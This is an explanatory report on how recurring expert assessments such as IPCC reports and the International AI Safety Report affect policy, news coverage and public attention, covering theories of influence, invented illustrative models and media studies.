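# How recurring expert assessments of technology risk affect policy and public attention

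## What recurring expert assessments are and what counts as influence

A recurring expert assessment is a public report, repeated at intervals, in which a group of specialists gathers the existing knowledge about a problem and judges how reliable it is. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 governments that the United Nations set up in 1988. It published its first assessment in 1990 and began publishing its sixth in 2021. Similar series cover forests, fresh water and biodiversity. Clark, Mitchell and Cash report in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that two or three global assessments a year appeared on climate, ozone and acid rain alone between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. By 2003 large assessments were under way on at least a dozen environmental issues.

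Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, has had a counterpart since 2024 in the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned the report at a 2023 summit in Britain. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), 96 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for the 2025 Paris summit. The United Nations has since formed a scientific panel on AI modeled on the IPCC.

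Whether recurring expert assessments influence governments and the public, or lead them to stop listening, depends first on how one defines an assessment and an effect.

### What makes a report an assessment

Clark and colleagues define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to help decision makers, who may work in a ministry, a company, a laboratory or a campaign group. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can easily identify the product, the participants and the authority behind it. They exclude advice that an expert gives a minister in confidence, because earlier research had led them to suspect that public and private advice succeed or fail for very different reasons.

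A single study reports what one team found. An assessment weighs many studies, although the distinction is not strict because some assessments include new research. An open letter states a warning or a demand and collects signatures. Its signatories do not have to present contrary evidence, and no reviewer checks the text against the literature. A forecast gives a probability or a date for an outcome. Assessments often contain forecasts, but the IPCC's temperature projections are conditional. They estimate the warming that would follow from a particular path of emissions, without predicting which path the world will take.

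### One cycle of the IPCC

The IPCC mostly assesses research that others have published. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The Panel, made up of the member governments, then decides whether to go ahead and sets the scope, schedule and budget. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's Bureau (its scientific officers) nominate authors, and the Bureau chooses among the nominees. It looks for expertise, a balance of regions and of men and women, and some people who are new to IPCC reports. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

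The authors write a first draft, and experts registered as reviewers comment on it. A second draft goes to experts and governments at the same time, with the first version of a short summary for policymakers. Governments then comment in writing on the final draft of that summary. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and each chapter has Review Editors who check that the authors have taken the comments into account. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the sixth assessment, fewer than 14,000 of them from the last government round. Reviewers may not quote the drafts while work on the report continues. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers along with the finished report.

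In the next stage, which has no equivalent in academic publishing, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line. A line stays only if every government present agrees to it. Live Science reports that the authors can veto text they consider inaccurate. The IPCC (2024) calls this procedure "approval" and distinguishes it from "acceptance", the lighter endorsement governments give the full report without discussing it line by line. After acceptance, the authors may make only minor wording changes to the chapters or changes that make them consistent with the summary.

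In 2021, approval of the IPCC summary took two weeks of online sessions. *IPCC*, McSweeney's (2021) comparison of successive summaries for the website Carbon Brief, reports that Luxembourg's delegates proposed calling the human role in warming "unequivocal". The Netherlands, France, Britain, Jamaica and others backed them, while Saudi Arabia, China and India objected. Saudi Arabia eventually accepted a compromise with a small editorial change, and the sentence was approved.

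Release followed within days. The summary condensed more than 3,000 pages to about 40. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter on this last stage, describes such summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated products, with sentences that are reused in ministers' speeches, news stories and negotiations. Much of any public effect an IPCC report has therefore comes through a text that governments have already agreed to. That makes the findings awkward for a government to disown later, but it also means that states with an interest in milder wording have had a chance to argue for it.

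### How the wording on human responsibility hardened

Escalation means that a later report states greater confidence, greater danger or less time than an earlier one. The standard example is the IPCC's headline sentence on whether humans have caused global warming. The percentages below follow the scale printed in the fifth assessment's *Summary for Policymakers* (Alexander, Allen and colleagues, 2013).

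| Year | What the IPCC claimed | Degree of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Humankind is "capable of raising" the average surface temperature | None given |
| 1995 | There is "a discernible human influence on global climate" | "The balance of evidence suggests" |
| 2001 | Rising greenhouse gas concentrations caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | Likely (66–100%) |
| 2007 | The human-made rise in greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Very likely (90–100%) |
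| 2013 | Human influence has been the "dominant cause" of the warming since the mid-20th century | Extremely likely (95–100%) |
| 2021 | Human influence "has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" | Unequivocal |

Over three decades the claim grew firmer, as the right-hand column shows, but its content also changed, as the middle column shows. In 1990 the IPCC did not expect to detect the effect unequivocally for a decade or more, as the reference publisher EBSCO notes. The 1995 sentence ends a paragraph that is otherwise about limits. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of that year first warns that the signal was still emerging from the noise of natural variability and that key factors remained uncertain.

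The 2001 and 2007 statements can be compared directly because they are nearly the same. The IPCC (2007) quoted its 2001 sentence, called the new one an advance on it, and raised the likelihood. In 2013 both the likelihood and the statement changed. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, set the 2007 sentence beside a more detailed one from the 2013 summary. The 2007 sentence attributed most of the warming to greenhouse gases. In the 2013 sentence, the IPCC attributed more than half of the warming to greenhouse gases and other human influences combined, and its best estimate was close to all of it. The IPCC's headline version that year used a shorter phrase about a dominant cause.

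The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* of 2021 applies "unequivocal", the strongest word in the series, to the rather modest claim that humans have warmed the planet, without specifying how much of the warming they caused. The IPCC (2007) had already used the word in its synthesis report, but only for the warming itself, not its cause. A researcher who codes the terms as points on a single scale and plots public opinion against them is therefore treating different claims as one.

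The series also cannot express any more certainty on this question. McSweeney records that Ed Hawkins, a co-author, told a press briefing in 2021 that "we cannot be any more certain". Later reports can still give stronger warnings, but only about the danger or the timing.

An expert body can become more confident that a risk is real while lowering its estimate of how severe it will be. In the 1995 summary where it first reported a discernible human influence on climate, the IPCC projected about 2°C of further warming by 2100 under its middle scenario, roughly a third less than its best estimate in 1990. It also cut projected sea-level rise by about a quarter, to about 50 cm. The projections fell because the IPCC used lower emission scenarios, included the cooling effect of sulphate particles, and improved its treatment of the carbon cycle.

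A second case is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC put it at about 3°C in 2007 and 3°C in 2021, but the likely range narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C in the 2013 report to 2.5–4°C in 2021, according to McSweeney. Both the mildest outcomes and some of the worst became less plausible.

A drop in confidence can also be a reason for more concern. In 2013 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that the Atlantic currents that carry warm water towards Europe would collapse this century, but in 2021 it had only medium confidence that they would not. Arctic sea ice is the clearest example of a risk that later assessments expected sooner. In 2013 the IPCC projected a September without ice this century only under very high emissions, and in 2021 it judged one likely before 2050 under all five of its scenarios.

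A reported figure can also rise partly because the way it is estimated has changed. The IPCC's figure for warming to date rose from 0.78°C in 2013 to 1.09°C in 2021, but about a tenth of a degree of that increase came from better data and methods rather than further warming.

### What can change after a report

Influence is a change in beliefs, agendas, policies or behaviour that would not have happened without the assessment. Clark and colleagues began with a narrower idea, under which an assessment had influence if governments adopted policies they would otherwise not have adopted. They gave it up because effects in this field are often indirect and slow, and a search confined to policy missed most of them. Their wider scheme takes in who is involved in an issue, what those people believe and want, how they frame the problem, what they do about it, and the state of the environment itself.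 For evidence about governments and publics, seven outcomes need keeping apart:

- Coverage: how many news items editors run on a report or its subject, and how prominently.
- Attention: how much people notice the issue. Researchers often use coverage as a stand-in, but searches and survey questions about what people have heard come closer.
- Concern: how serious or worrying people think the problem is.
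- Policy support: whether they favour a particular measure, ideally with its cost stated.
- Agenda change: whether officials and legislators take the problem up, for instance in hearings, bills or summit communiqués.
- Law: a binding rule.
- Change in the risk itself: for climate, lower emissions and less warming than there would have been.

The later outcomes on this list matter more, but they can occur without the earlier ones. A regulator may act on a report that hardly anyone has heard of, and a week of front-page coverage can pass without changing any laws. Someone can be very worried about the climate and still vote against a fuel tax. Evidence for one outcome is therefore weak evidence for the next. The earlier outcomes are also the easiest to measure. A researcher can count news stories by the day, while emissions respond over decades and depend on prices, growth and technology as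 well as policy.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

People who study how governments handle research also distinguish between the ways readers use it. Use is instrumental when a report feeds directly into a decision. For example, a case study by Anthony Patt, in the volume introduced by Clark and colleagues, describes farmers in Zimbabwe, some of whom used forecasts of El Niño rainfall to help choose what to plant. Use is conceptual when a report changes how people understand a problem without settling a decision. Susanne Moser's study of Maine and Hawaii, in the same volume, fits this description. Projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy there, but they contributed to longer-term changes in how both states dealt with the issue. Use is symbolic when a report justifies a position that somebody already held. An example would be a finance minister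 who decides on a fuel tax to close a budget gap and then quotes the IPCC in the speech announcing it.

The kind of use an observer expects to find depends on how they think governments work. If policymakers compare the costs and benefits of their options and welcome information that improves the comparison, instrumental use should be common. Clark and colleagues contrast this with the older argument that officials are short of time, settle for a good enough choice, and absorb science as one of many contributions to a long debate, which makes conceptual use more likely. Many scholars of international relations are more suspicious and expect states to treat scientific information from abroad as a tool of someone else's interests.

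Influence is hard to measure because the most visible uses of a report are not necessarily the most influential. Symbolic use produces the most quotations, in speeches and preambles, but may reflect no change of mind in the person quoting. Conceptual use can reshape a debate while leaving hardly any citations. Counting how often governments mention a report therefore tends to overrate the influence of symbolic use and miss that of conceptual use. Symbolic use can still change an outcome through the listener's beliefs, as when a minister's quotation persuades an undecided colleague. Clark and colleagues hold that assessments have influence only through somebody's beliefs, and only if users find the work relevant and fairly produced as well as scientifically sound.

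### Why a change after a report need not come from it

If a parliament passes a climate law three months after an IPCC report, the report may have caused it, but so may an election, a heatwave or an industrial accident around the same time. Governments also schedule the negotiations that the assessments they commission are meant to inform. Bommasani describes the IPCC's reports as closely tied to the Kyoto protocol and the Paris agreement, and takes this as a sign of their weight. The same tie makes the reports' separate effect hard to see, because a summit would bring ministers, campaigners and reporters even without a new report. The International AI Safety Report raises the same difficulty, since its publication was timed for the Paris AI summit.

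The influence of climate assessments is also hard to separate from the effect of warming itself. In 1995 the IPCC observed that the match between predicted and observed patterns of warming was improving with time, as one would expect of a growing human signal, and the IPCC (2007) attributed part of its later gain in confidence to stronger signals. The same warming also gave people hotter summers, so if public concern rises as the reports' wording becomes firmer, warming may be causing both.

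A government that asks for an assessment has usually begun to take the problem seriously already, and that concern can lead to both the request and the later law. Clark and colleagues add that issues also change, with or without a report, as technical solutions spread and people's views of acceptable behaviour shift. To estimate a report's influence credibly, researchers have to work out what would have happened without it. They can do that in an experiment by showing a report to some randomly chosen people and not to others, but they cannot randomly withhold an IPCC report from some of the world's parliaments.

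Comparing the months before and after a report's release can also understate its influence. Clark and colleagues concluded from their first round of cases that the printed report was the wrong thing to study in almost every case. Scientists and officials had been meeting, arguing and revising their views long before publication, and the influence seemed to come from that process. Over the several years of an IPCC cycle, governments agree on the outline, comment on the second draft and negotiate the summary, so anything their officials learn from this work, they learn before the report is released.

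## Why repetition could build pressure or wear out an audience

Theories that predict growing influence are mostly about officials and specialists, while those that predict fading influence are mostly about the wider public, so both could be true of the same series of reports. An official who has commented on several rounds of IPCC drafts brings more knowledge to the next round, but a newspaper reader who sees only the headlines may find it hard to tell a new report from the previous one.

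### How officials absorb research

*Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) draws on interviews in which Weiss and her colleagues asked 155 senior officials in American federal, state and local mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Only 7% described a specific use, although the interviewers pressed for examples. Another 22% said they did not use research consciously but thought it entered their thinking anyway.

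Weiss had two explanations for the shortage of specific examples. Officials absorb findings into their general knowledge and forget where they came from. Many policies also build up from small steps in many offices, where staff act on what they already know, so there is no single decision for which anyone could consult a study. One federal official did trace their agency's greater emphasis on out-patient services to data showing that such services could treat most alcoholics.

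If assessments work this way, a tenth report could have considerable influence without any official thinking to credit it. But the interviews are weaker evidence about repetition, because they covered research in general rather than a series of reports from one body, and because they relied on officials' own accounts, which were so favourable that Weiss at first distrusted them. An official who has already accepted a finding also has little to learn from seeing it confirmed.

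The political scientist Paul Sabatier argued that researchers should follow a policy dispute for a decade or more. He thought people form rival coalitions around basic beliefs, which they give up reluctantly, but learn more readily about details such as the size of a risk or the cost of a measure. Clark and colleagues cite him for the idea that continuing contact can lead the people concerned with an issue to agree on what the problem is and what to do about it. A recurring assessment provides such contact regularly, so a tenth report should have more influence than a first if many of the same people keep taking part. A ministry that sends a new delegate each time loses much of the benefit.

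### Evidence waiting for a political opening

Governments deal with only a few problems at a time, so an official may understand a problem well and still leave it alone. Researchers call the competition among problems for government attention agenda setting. In studies of the news media, audiences tend to consider an issue more important the more coverage it gets. Each new assessment gives editors another occasion to cover the issue, so a series should keep it on the agenda better than a single report, as long as editors keep covering it.

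The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how issues get from the agenda into policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes its three separate "streams": problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists are working on, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Major change becomes possible when all three come together during a brief window of opportunity. Kingdon built on an older model of organisations as "garbage cans". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this model as one in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

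A proposal usually has to exist before the window opens, since attention tends to fade before anyone can design one. Kingdon described a "softening up" in which specialists try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then amend them after criticism and propose them again, often for years, as passages from his book in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* show. Someone must also connect the finished proposal with a problem at the right time. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. The IPCC does not recommend policies, so others have to develop proposals and connect them with problems.

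Repeated assessments could help by making a problem familiar before anything dramatic happens. Kingdon thought that even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Earlier reports could have put it there, even if they were neglected at the time. The 1985 conference at Villach, Austria, may be an example, because scientists' conclusions about warming drew more political interest than similar earlier ones. But Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If nobody has prepared a workable policy, another report on the danger alone may achieve no more than the first.

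Kingdon's theory therefore gives no reason to expect a steady rise. A tenth report in a quiet year could do less than a third report that comes out after a heatwave and a change of government. This flexibility also makes the theory hard to test. If researchers identify a policy window only by the passage of a law, a report that led to no law can't count as evidence against the theory. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later chapters on the theory, but only 334 that applied it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the theory's terms without agreeing on what they mean.

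Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who have tracked American policy over decades, offered a reason why nothing seems to happen for long periods. A small group of agencies, legislators and interested industries often runs an area of policy and disregards information that does not fit its shared view of the issue. For example, officials who saw pesticides as a way to increase harvests once ignored their environmental effects. When outsiders spread a different view, other committees, courts and journalists take up the issue, each drawing in more, and policy can change fast. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes it as a jump from one stable or slowly changing state to another with a much higher or lower level of output.

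After nine reports without a visible response, an observer therefore can't tell whether the tenth will draw a large response or whether no report ever will. A large response can also go against the experts if an opposing group succeeds in changing how people see the issue.

### Why public interest may fade

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely pays close attention to one domestic issue for long, even if the problem remains largely unsolved. He divided the rise and fall of attention into five stages. In the first, the problem is already serious and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second, dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that the country can quickly solve the problem. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind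 the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. In the fourth, interest declines as some people become discouraged, some get bored, and others feel so threatened that they avoid thinking about the problem. By this time a newer issue is usually competing for attention. In the fifth, the old issue receives little attention, with occasional revivals.

In Downs's account, boredom contributes to the decline in attention, but the decline begins when people realise what a solution would cost, which could happen after one report or ten. Downs also expected issues that had gone through the cycle to get more attention on average than issues the public had yet to discover. He argued that the agencies and programmes politicians create during the alarm almost always outlast it. A tenth assessment would therefore reach a less excited public than one published when the public discovered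 the problem, but it would also reach officials whose job is to read it.

Downs applied the cycle only to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack any continuing excitement. Climate change arises from arrangements that benefit many people, but it harms more than a minority. Frontier AI may remain exciting enough to stay in the news while companies keep releasing new systems. Critics have also faulted Downs for neglecting how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another.

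In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte developed a fuller explanation of why a threat can drive people away. In her model, people who meet a warning first judge whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If they don't think so, they ignore the warning. If they feel threatened, they consider whether a remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

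In Witte's model, increasingly alarming warnings raise the threat, which helps only if belief in a remedy also rises. A tenth report that is more frightening than the first but offers no better remedy should produce more avoidance. The order of publication may matter too. The IPCC released its volume on physical science in August 2021 and its volume on reducing emissions in April 2022, so the public heard about the danger eight months before the remedies. Witte's model fits health campaigns best, since a smoker can stop smoking. No individual can cut a country's emissions or change how a company trains an AI system, although a voter may see support for a law as a remedy.

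### Decay and habituation in an invented example

Decay means that a message's effect fades over time, while habituation means that the audience responds less with each repetition. A survey taken years after a report may show little effect in either case, but decay and habituation have different consequences for a series of reports.

Suppose that each report raises support for a policy by E percentage points, and that a share r of any gain survives until the next report. Support above its starting level is E after the first report, E + rE after the second, and after report n it is

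E(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

With E = 4 and r = 0.5, support is 4 points after the first report, 6 after the second and 7 after the third. It can never exceed 8 points, because at that level support would lose 4 points before the next report, and that report would add only 4 back.

The time between reports matters as much as the speed of decay. If a gain has a half-life of one month and reports appear yearly, only 1/4,096 of it survives until the next report, so each report starts almost from zero. The IPCC's assessments have come about six years apart. Even with a half-life of a year, only 1/64 of a gain would last from one assessment to the next.

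We can add habituation by assuming that each report has an effect 20% smaller than the one before, while half of any gain still remains when the next report comes out. The table shows how many percentage points support is above its starting level immediately after each report.

| Assumption | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 5 | Report 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect each time, half survives | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
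| Same effect each time, one-month half-life, yearly reports | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Effect shrinks by 20% each time, half survives | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

With habituation, support peaks after the second report and then falls, because the new gains no longer make up for decay. The tenth report adds only about half a point. With rapid decay and no habituation, the tenth report still adds 4 points, but a pollster who always asked just before publication would find almost no gain and might conclude that people had stopped listening.

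Publishing more often would counteract decay but could make habituation worse. In laboratory studies, a habituated response tends to recover after a pause, and a new or stronger stimulus can revive it. Making each report stronger than the last might therefore help. To keep the gain at 4 points in this example, each report would need to have 25% more effect on a fresh audience than the one before. The IPCC can no longer strengthen its sentence on human responsibility.

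Gains can also shrink because fewer people are left to persuade. Suppose 40% of people do not yet support a policy and each report persuades a tenth of the remaining non-supporters. Support will rise by 4 percentage points, then 3.6, then about 3.2, even if people stay just as attentive. These gains add up as long as the people persuaded do not change their minds.

The same arithmetic can produce the sudden change that Baumgartner and Jones described. Suppose a parliament acts only when support is 7.9 points above its starting level. If each report adds 4 points and half the accumulated gain survives until the next report, support is 7.88 points above that level after the sixth report and 7.94 after the seventh. Six reports would fail and the seventh would succeed, even though it persuaded no more people than the others. If the parliament required 8.5 points, no number of reports would be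 enough.

### What an audience can infer from a quiet year

A person can grow used to a warning without trusting its source any less. In the false alarm effect, by contrast, people trust a source less, or respond less to its warnings, after it warns of events that do not happen. Some loss of trust is reasonable, and a second invented example shows how much.

Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or alarmist. If the source is reliable, its warning implies a 10% chance of visible harm that year, so the chance of a quiet year, one without visible harm, is 90%. If it is alarmist, its warning carries no information, and the chance of a quiet year is 99%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a quiet year multiplies the even starting odds that the source is reliable by 0.90/0.99, which gives about 0.91 to 1. The listener's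 confidence in the source therefore falls only from 50% to 48%.

If the warning had implied a 90% chance of harm, a quiet year would have had only a 10% chance if the source were reliable. After a quiet year, the odds that the source was reliable would fall to about 0.10 to 1, which is 9% confidence.

Each warning followed by a quiet year further reduces confidence in the source. Ten such warnings of a 10% chance would reduce the odds to about 0.39 to 1, or 28% confidence. Confidence would fall faster if the warnings escalated. If the source raised its figure from 10% to 30% and then 50% over three quiet years, the odds would fall to about 0.32 to 1, compared with 0.75 to 1 if it had stayed at 10%. But one year of visible harm after a 10% warning would multiply the odds by ten, enough to offset about 24 quiet years.

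How much a quiet year should reduce trust in a source depends on what the source claimed. An IPCC projection for 2100 implies little about whether next year will be quiet, so a quiet year should barely reduce trust in the IPCC. But a listener who remembers the projection as a warning of imminent catastrophe will still trust the IPCC much less.

Successful prevention creates a similar problem. If governments act on a warning and reduce the chance of harm from 90% to 10%, the odds should fall only to 0.91 to 1. Someone who doesn't know that governments acted would lower the odds to 0.10 to 1. Field studies can test whether people respond to false alarms this way.

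### Observations that would separate the theories

A weak public response to a tenth report is consistent with nearly all of these theories, so counting headlines or laws after each report cannot distinguish between them, though more specific observations could.

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual learning | Officials with long involvement have changed their views most, whether or not they cite the reports | Long-serving officials and newcomers hold the same views |
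| Kingdon's windows | Similar reports lead to laws only when a proposal is ready and politicians are receptive | Laws follow reports equally often whatever the political conditions |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Policy barely moves for years, then changes quickly as new institutions take up the issue | Policy moves a little after each report |
| Downs's cycle | Interest falls as people learn what a solution costs, even if they have seen few reports | Interest stays high after the costs become clear |
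| Decay | Support rises equally after each report but fades before the next | Gains last for years |
| Habituation | People who have seen many reports respond less to a new one than people who have seen none | Both groups respond alike |
| False alarm effect | Trust falls after quiet years, most of all when the warning implied likely and early harm | Trust does not change after quiet years |
| Threat without a remedy | Adding a credible remedy to the same warning reduces avoidance | The remedy makes no difference |

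To test for habituation, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see one message or several, and then measure how both groups respond to the same new message. People who have read ten climate reports by choice are unusually interested in the climate, and many were persuaded long ago, so their responses would not isolate the effect of repetition.

Habituation and the false alarm effect could look alike in a survey, because both leave people less responsive to a familiar source. Changing the source would help separate them. If people have lost trust in one panel, they should respond more strongly to the same warning from a panel they do trust. If they are tired of the warning itself, a new panel should make little difference.

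## News coverage when climate reports come out

Researchers measure news coverage of IPCC reports in two ways. Some count the articles or minutes of airtime about the report itself. Others count all climate change coverage around the release date and look for a rise. The results can differ because editors may run stories about a new report in place of other climate stories.

### British newspapers in 2013 and 2014

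The IPCC released its fifth assessment in three main volumes: physical science in September 2013, impacts on 31 March 2014, and mitigation (ways to limit warming) on 13 April. Hope (2014), in *Newspaper coverage of climate change drops despite release of major UN reports*, counted all climate articles in British newspapers, whether or not they mentioned the IPCC. The total was 559 in September 2013 and 452 in April 2014, hardly more than the 12-month average of 448.

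Stories about the two spring reports dominated April's climate coverage without raising the total, so they probably replaced other climate stories. The release dates explain little of the gap between April and September, because adding the 29 stories newspapers published on 31 March would bring April's total to 481, still well below September's. The highest count in those 12 months came in February, when floods started a debate about the effects of climate change.

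### American television from 2021 to 2023

The contrast was larger on American television during the sixth assessment. In *Corporate TV News spent over two hours covering landmark climate report*, Fisher and Cooper (2021) timed the coverage on 9 August 2021, when the physical-science report came out. They worked for Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group that wants more climate news. They searched transcripts for "climate", "global warming" or "global heating" near words such as "report", "study" or "IPCC", then timed the segments in which the report was the stated topic or at least two speakers discussed it. Media Matters' *Dire U.N. climate report garners only 16 minutes of coverage* gives figures for the first 24 hours after the mitigation report of April 2022.

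| Channel | Physical-science report, August 2021 (minutes) | Mitigation report, April 2022 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, CBS and NBC | About 13 | Just over 4 |
| PBS | Nearly 9 | 7½ |
| CNN | 33 | About 4 |
| MSNBC | 66 | 0 |
| Fox News | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 16 |

The total fell by almost 90%. A change of method is unlikely to be the reason, because in 2022 Media Matters also counted short items read out among other headlines, which could only have raised the total. But the fall was uneven across networks. MSNBC alone accounted for more than half of it, while PBS gave the two reports nearly equal time.

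The other two reports of that cycle also got little airtime. Media Matters' *National TV news' coverage of the latest IPCC report* describes a dramatic drop in coverage for the impacts report of February 2022. *Latest IPCC report calling for urgent action on climate change* (MacDonald, 2023) reports that the synthesis report of March 2023, which drew the whole assessment together, received 14 minutes on broadcast and cable news. Media Matters found that all three Fox News segments on the synthesis report mocked its findings.

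### Rival explanations for the drop within a cycle

Subject matter may partly explain why the IPCC's physical-science reports get more coverage than the volumes that follow. Hope suggests that the 2013 report gave journalists a bold headline, that scientists were more certain than ever of human responsibility for climate change, and that journalists struggled to find an angle on the next two. The 2021 report again offered a simple headline with the word "unequivocal". But in 2007, 2013 and 2021, the IPCC published the physical-science report first, so editors may have preferred its subject or may just have lost interest in IPCC reports after the first one. Separating these explanations would require the IPCC to publish the volumes in a different order.

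Competing news may also affect how much coverage the reports get. In spring 2014, the conflict in Ukraine and the search for a missing Malaysia Airlines plane filled the newspapers. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began four days before the IPCC released its impacts report in February 2022, and the war still dominated the news in April.

Despite the war, climate coverage on American broadcast television rose slightly in 2022, the year that IPCC reports nearly disappeared from the news. ABC, CBS, NBC and the Fox broadcast network spent about 1,316 minutes on the climate in 2021, according to Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2021*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, gives Media Matters' later totals as 1,374 minutes in 2022 and 1,032 in 2023. The war may still have crowded out the IPCC reports in the weeks when they appeared, but it is a weaker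 explanation for the 14 minutes in March 2023, when it was more than a year old.

The August 2021 report also came out at an unusually good time for attracting coverage. Fires were burning in Greece, Turkey and the American West, and a UN climate summit in Glasgow was less than three months away. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* records that many newspapers illustrated the report with burning buildings and trees in Greece, and that much of the commentary urged governments to act before the summit. However, the report competed for attention with a large infrastructure bill in the US Senate. The Columbia Journalism Review observed that reporters generally treated the two stories separately.

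Television programmes soon stopped mentioning the report, despite the fires. Media Matters' *TV news shows largely fail to mention IPCC climate report* (2021) found that only 13% of news shows mentioned it in their extreme weather segments around the time of its release.

### Studies that cover several assessment rounds

Some researchers use regression to separate a report's effect from that of other events. Regression estimates the effect of each kind of event while holding the others constant.

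*Climate change coverage* (Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt, 2013) reports that articles on climate change made up 0.62% of all articles in newspapers from 27 countries between 1997 and 2009. To explain the rises and falls in coverage, the team calculated the monthly share of climate articles in two leading newspapers each from Australia, Germany and India between 1996 and 2010 (*What Drives Media Attention for Climate Change?*, 2014). IPCC reports raised coverage in Germany but had no detectable effect in Australia or India. UN climate summits and the activities of international groups such as Greenpeace raised coverage in all three countries.

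The ranking was similar in nine German newspapers that published almost nine million articles between 1990 and 2021. In an average week, 1.56% of their articles mentioned climate change. An IPCC release raised that share by 0.61 percentage points in the week of publication, and the effects over the first two weeks added up to 1.1 points. A UN summit raised it by 2.6 points over five weeks. IPCC reports also prompted climate articles that did not mention the reports, the opposite of what seems to have happened in Britain in April 2014.

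The effect of IPCC reports on coverage in these newspapers grew from undetectable in 1992–2001 to 0.80 points in the next decade and 1.14 points in 2012–2021. This is evidence that German editors had not grown tired of the series by its sixth round. It is weaker evidence that the reports themselves had become more newsworthy, because climate coverage in general increased in the last decade, and summits, heatwaves and protests also had larger effects. The data stop before the 2022 reports.

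In the longest study, *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011) tested whether climate indicators, prominent international events and scientific findings drew the attention of the US news media and Congress. All three generally did, though their effects on the media and Congress differed. But the study used yearly figures, as Saunders, Grasso and Hedges (2018) point out in *Attention to climate change in British newspapers in three attention cycles (1997–2017)*. When an IPCC report and a summit fall in the same year, yearly figures cannot show which one raised coverage.

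Saunders and colleagues counted 6,884 articles with "climate change" in the title, using monthly figures for the Guardian, Times, Daily Telegraph and Daily Mail. From 2010 to 2017, an international policy event raised the share of such articles by more than half a percentage point, compared with an average share of about 0.25%. The effect was largest in the Guardian. However, Saunders and colleagues class both IPCC releases and summits as political events, so their result does not isolate the effect of the reports.

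Climate coverage was heavy in many countries in 2007, the year the IPCC released its fourth assessment, but the assessment seems to explain only part of it. Saunders and colleagues cite research by the geographer Mike Hulme, who found only 55 articles in ten British newspapers on the release and content of the reports. Worldwide, coverage peaked in April, July and November. The IPCC released the three main volumes in February, April and May and the synthesis report in November, so the July peak must have had another cause.

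### How newspapers changed the tone

A change in what articles contain might matter more than growth in their number. In *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016) examined 1,010 texts from the five assessment rounds between 1990 and 2014, comparing the IPCC's summaries with British and American newspapers and with news and editorials in the journals *Nature* and *Science*.

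Barkemeyer and colleagues measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives lower scores to texts with longer sentences and words. IPCC summaries averaged 20 and tabloid articles 50. The 2014 mitigation summary scored 6.7, the lowest in the sample, after government delegates' changes during the approval session lowered its score by 5.3 points. In the fourth and fifth assessments, readability fell in five of the eight sessions compared, usually those where delegates disagreed most. The difficult text may help explain why British journalists found no clear angle on mitigation in 2014, but one report is little evidence.

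Barkemeyer and colleagues measured tone with software that counts positive and negative words. They treated the average tone of all the IPCC summaries as neutral. By that standard, newspaper coverage became more pessimistic with each round of reports, while the tone of the two scientific journals changed little. The tabloids often used words such as "flood", "disaster" and "death".

Newspaper readers may therefore have noticed a stronger escalation than people who read only the summaries. But because the benchmark is a single average, the trend does not show how much of the darker tone came from worse findings and how much from journalists' choice of words. The tabloid figure for the 2001 round is also unreliable because it is based on five articles.

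### From settled science to solutions

A frame emphasises some aspects of an issue and plays down others. The University of Exeter's *A difficult climate* summarises a 2015 study in which Saffron O'Neill and colleagues identified ten frames in newspaper, television and Twitter coverage of the fifth assessment. The five dominant frames were settled science, uncertain science, the role of science, political or ideological struggle, and disaster. Economics, health, security, morality and opportunity appeared much less often.

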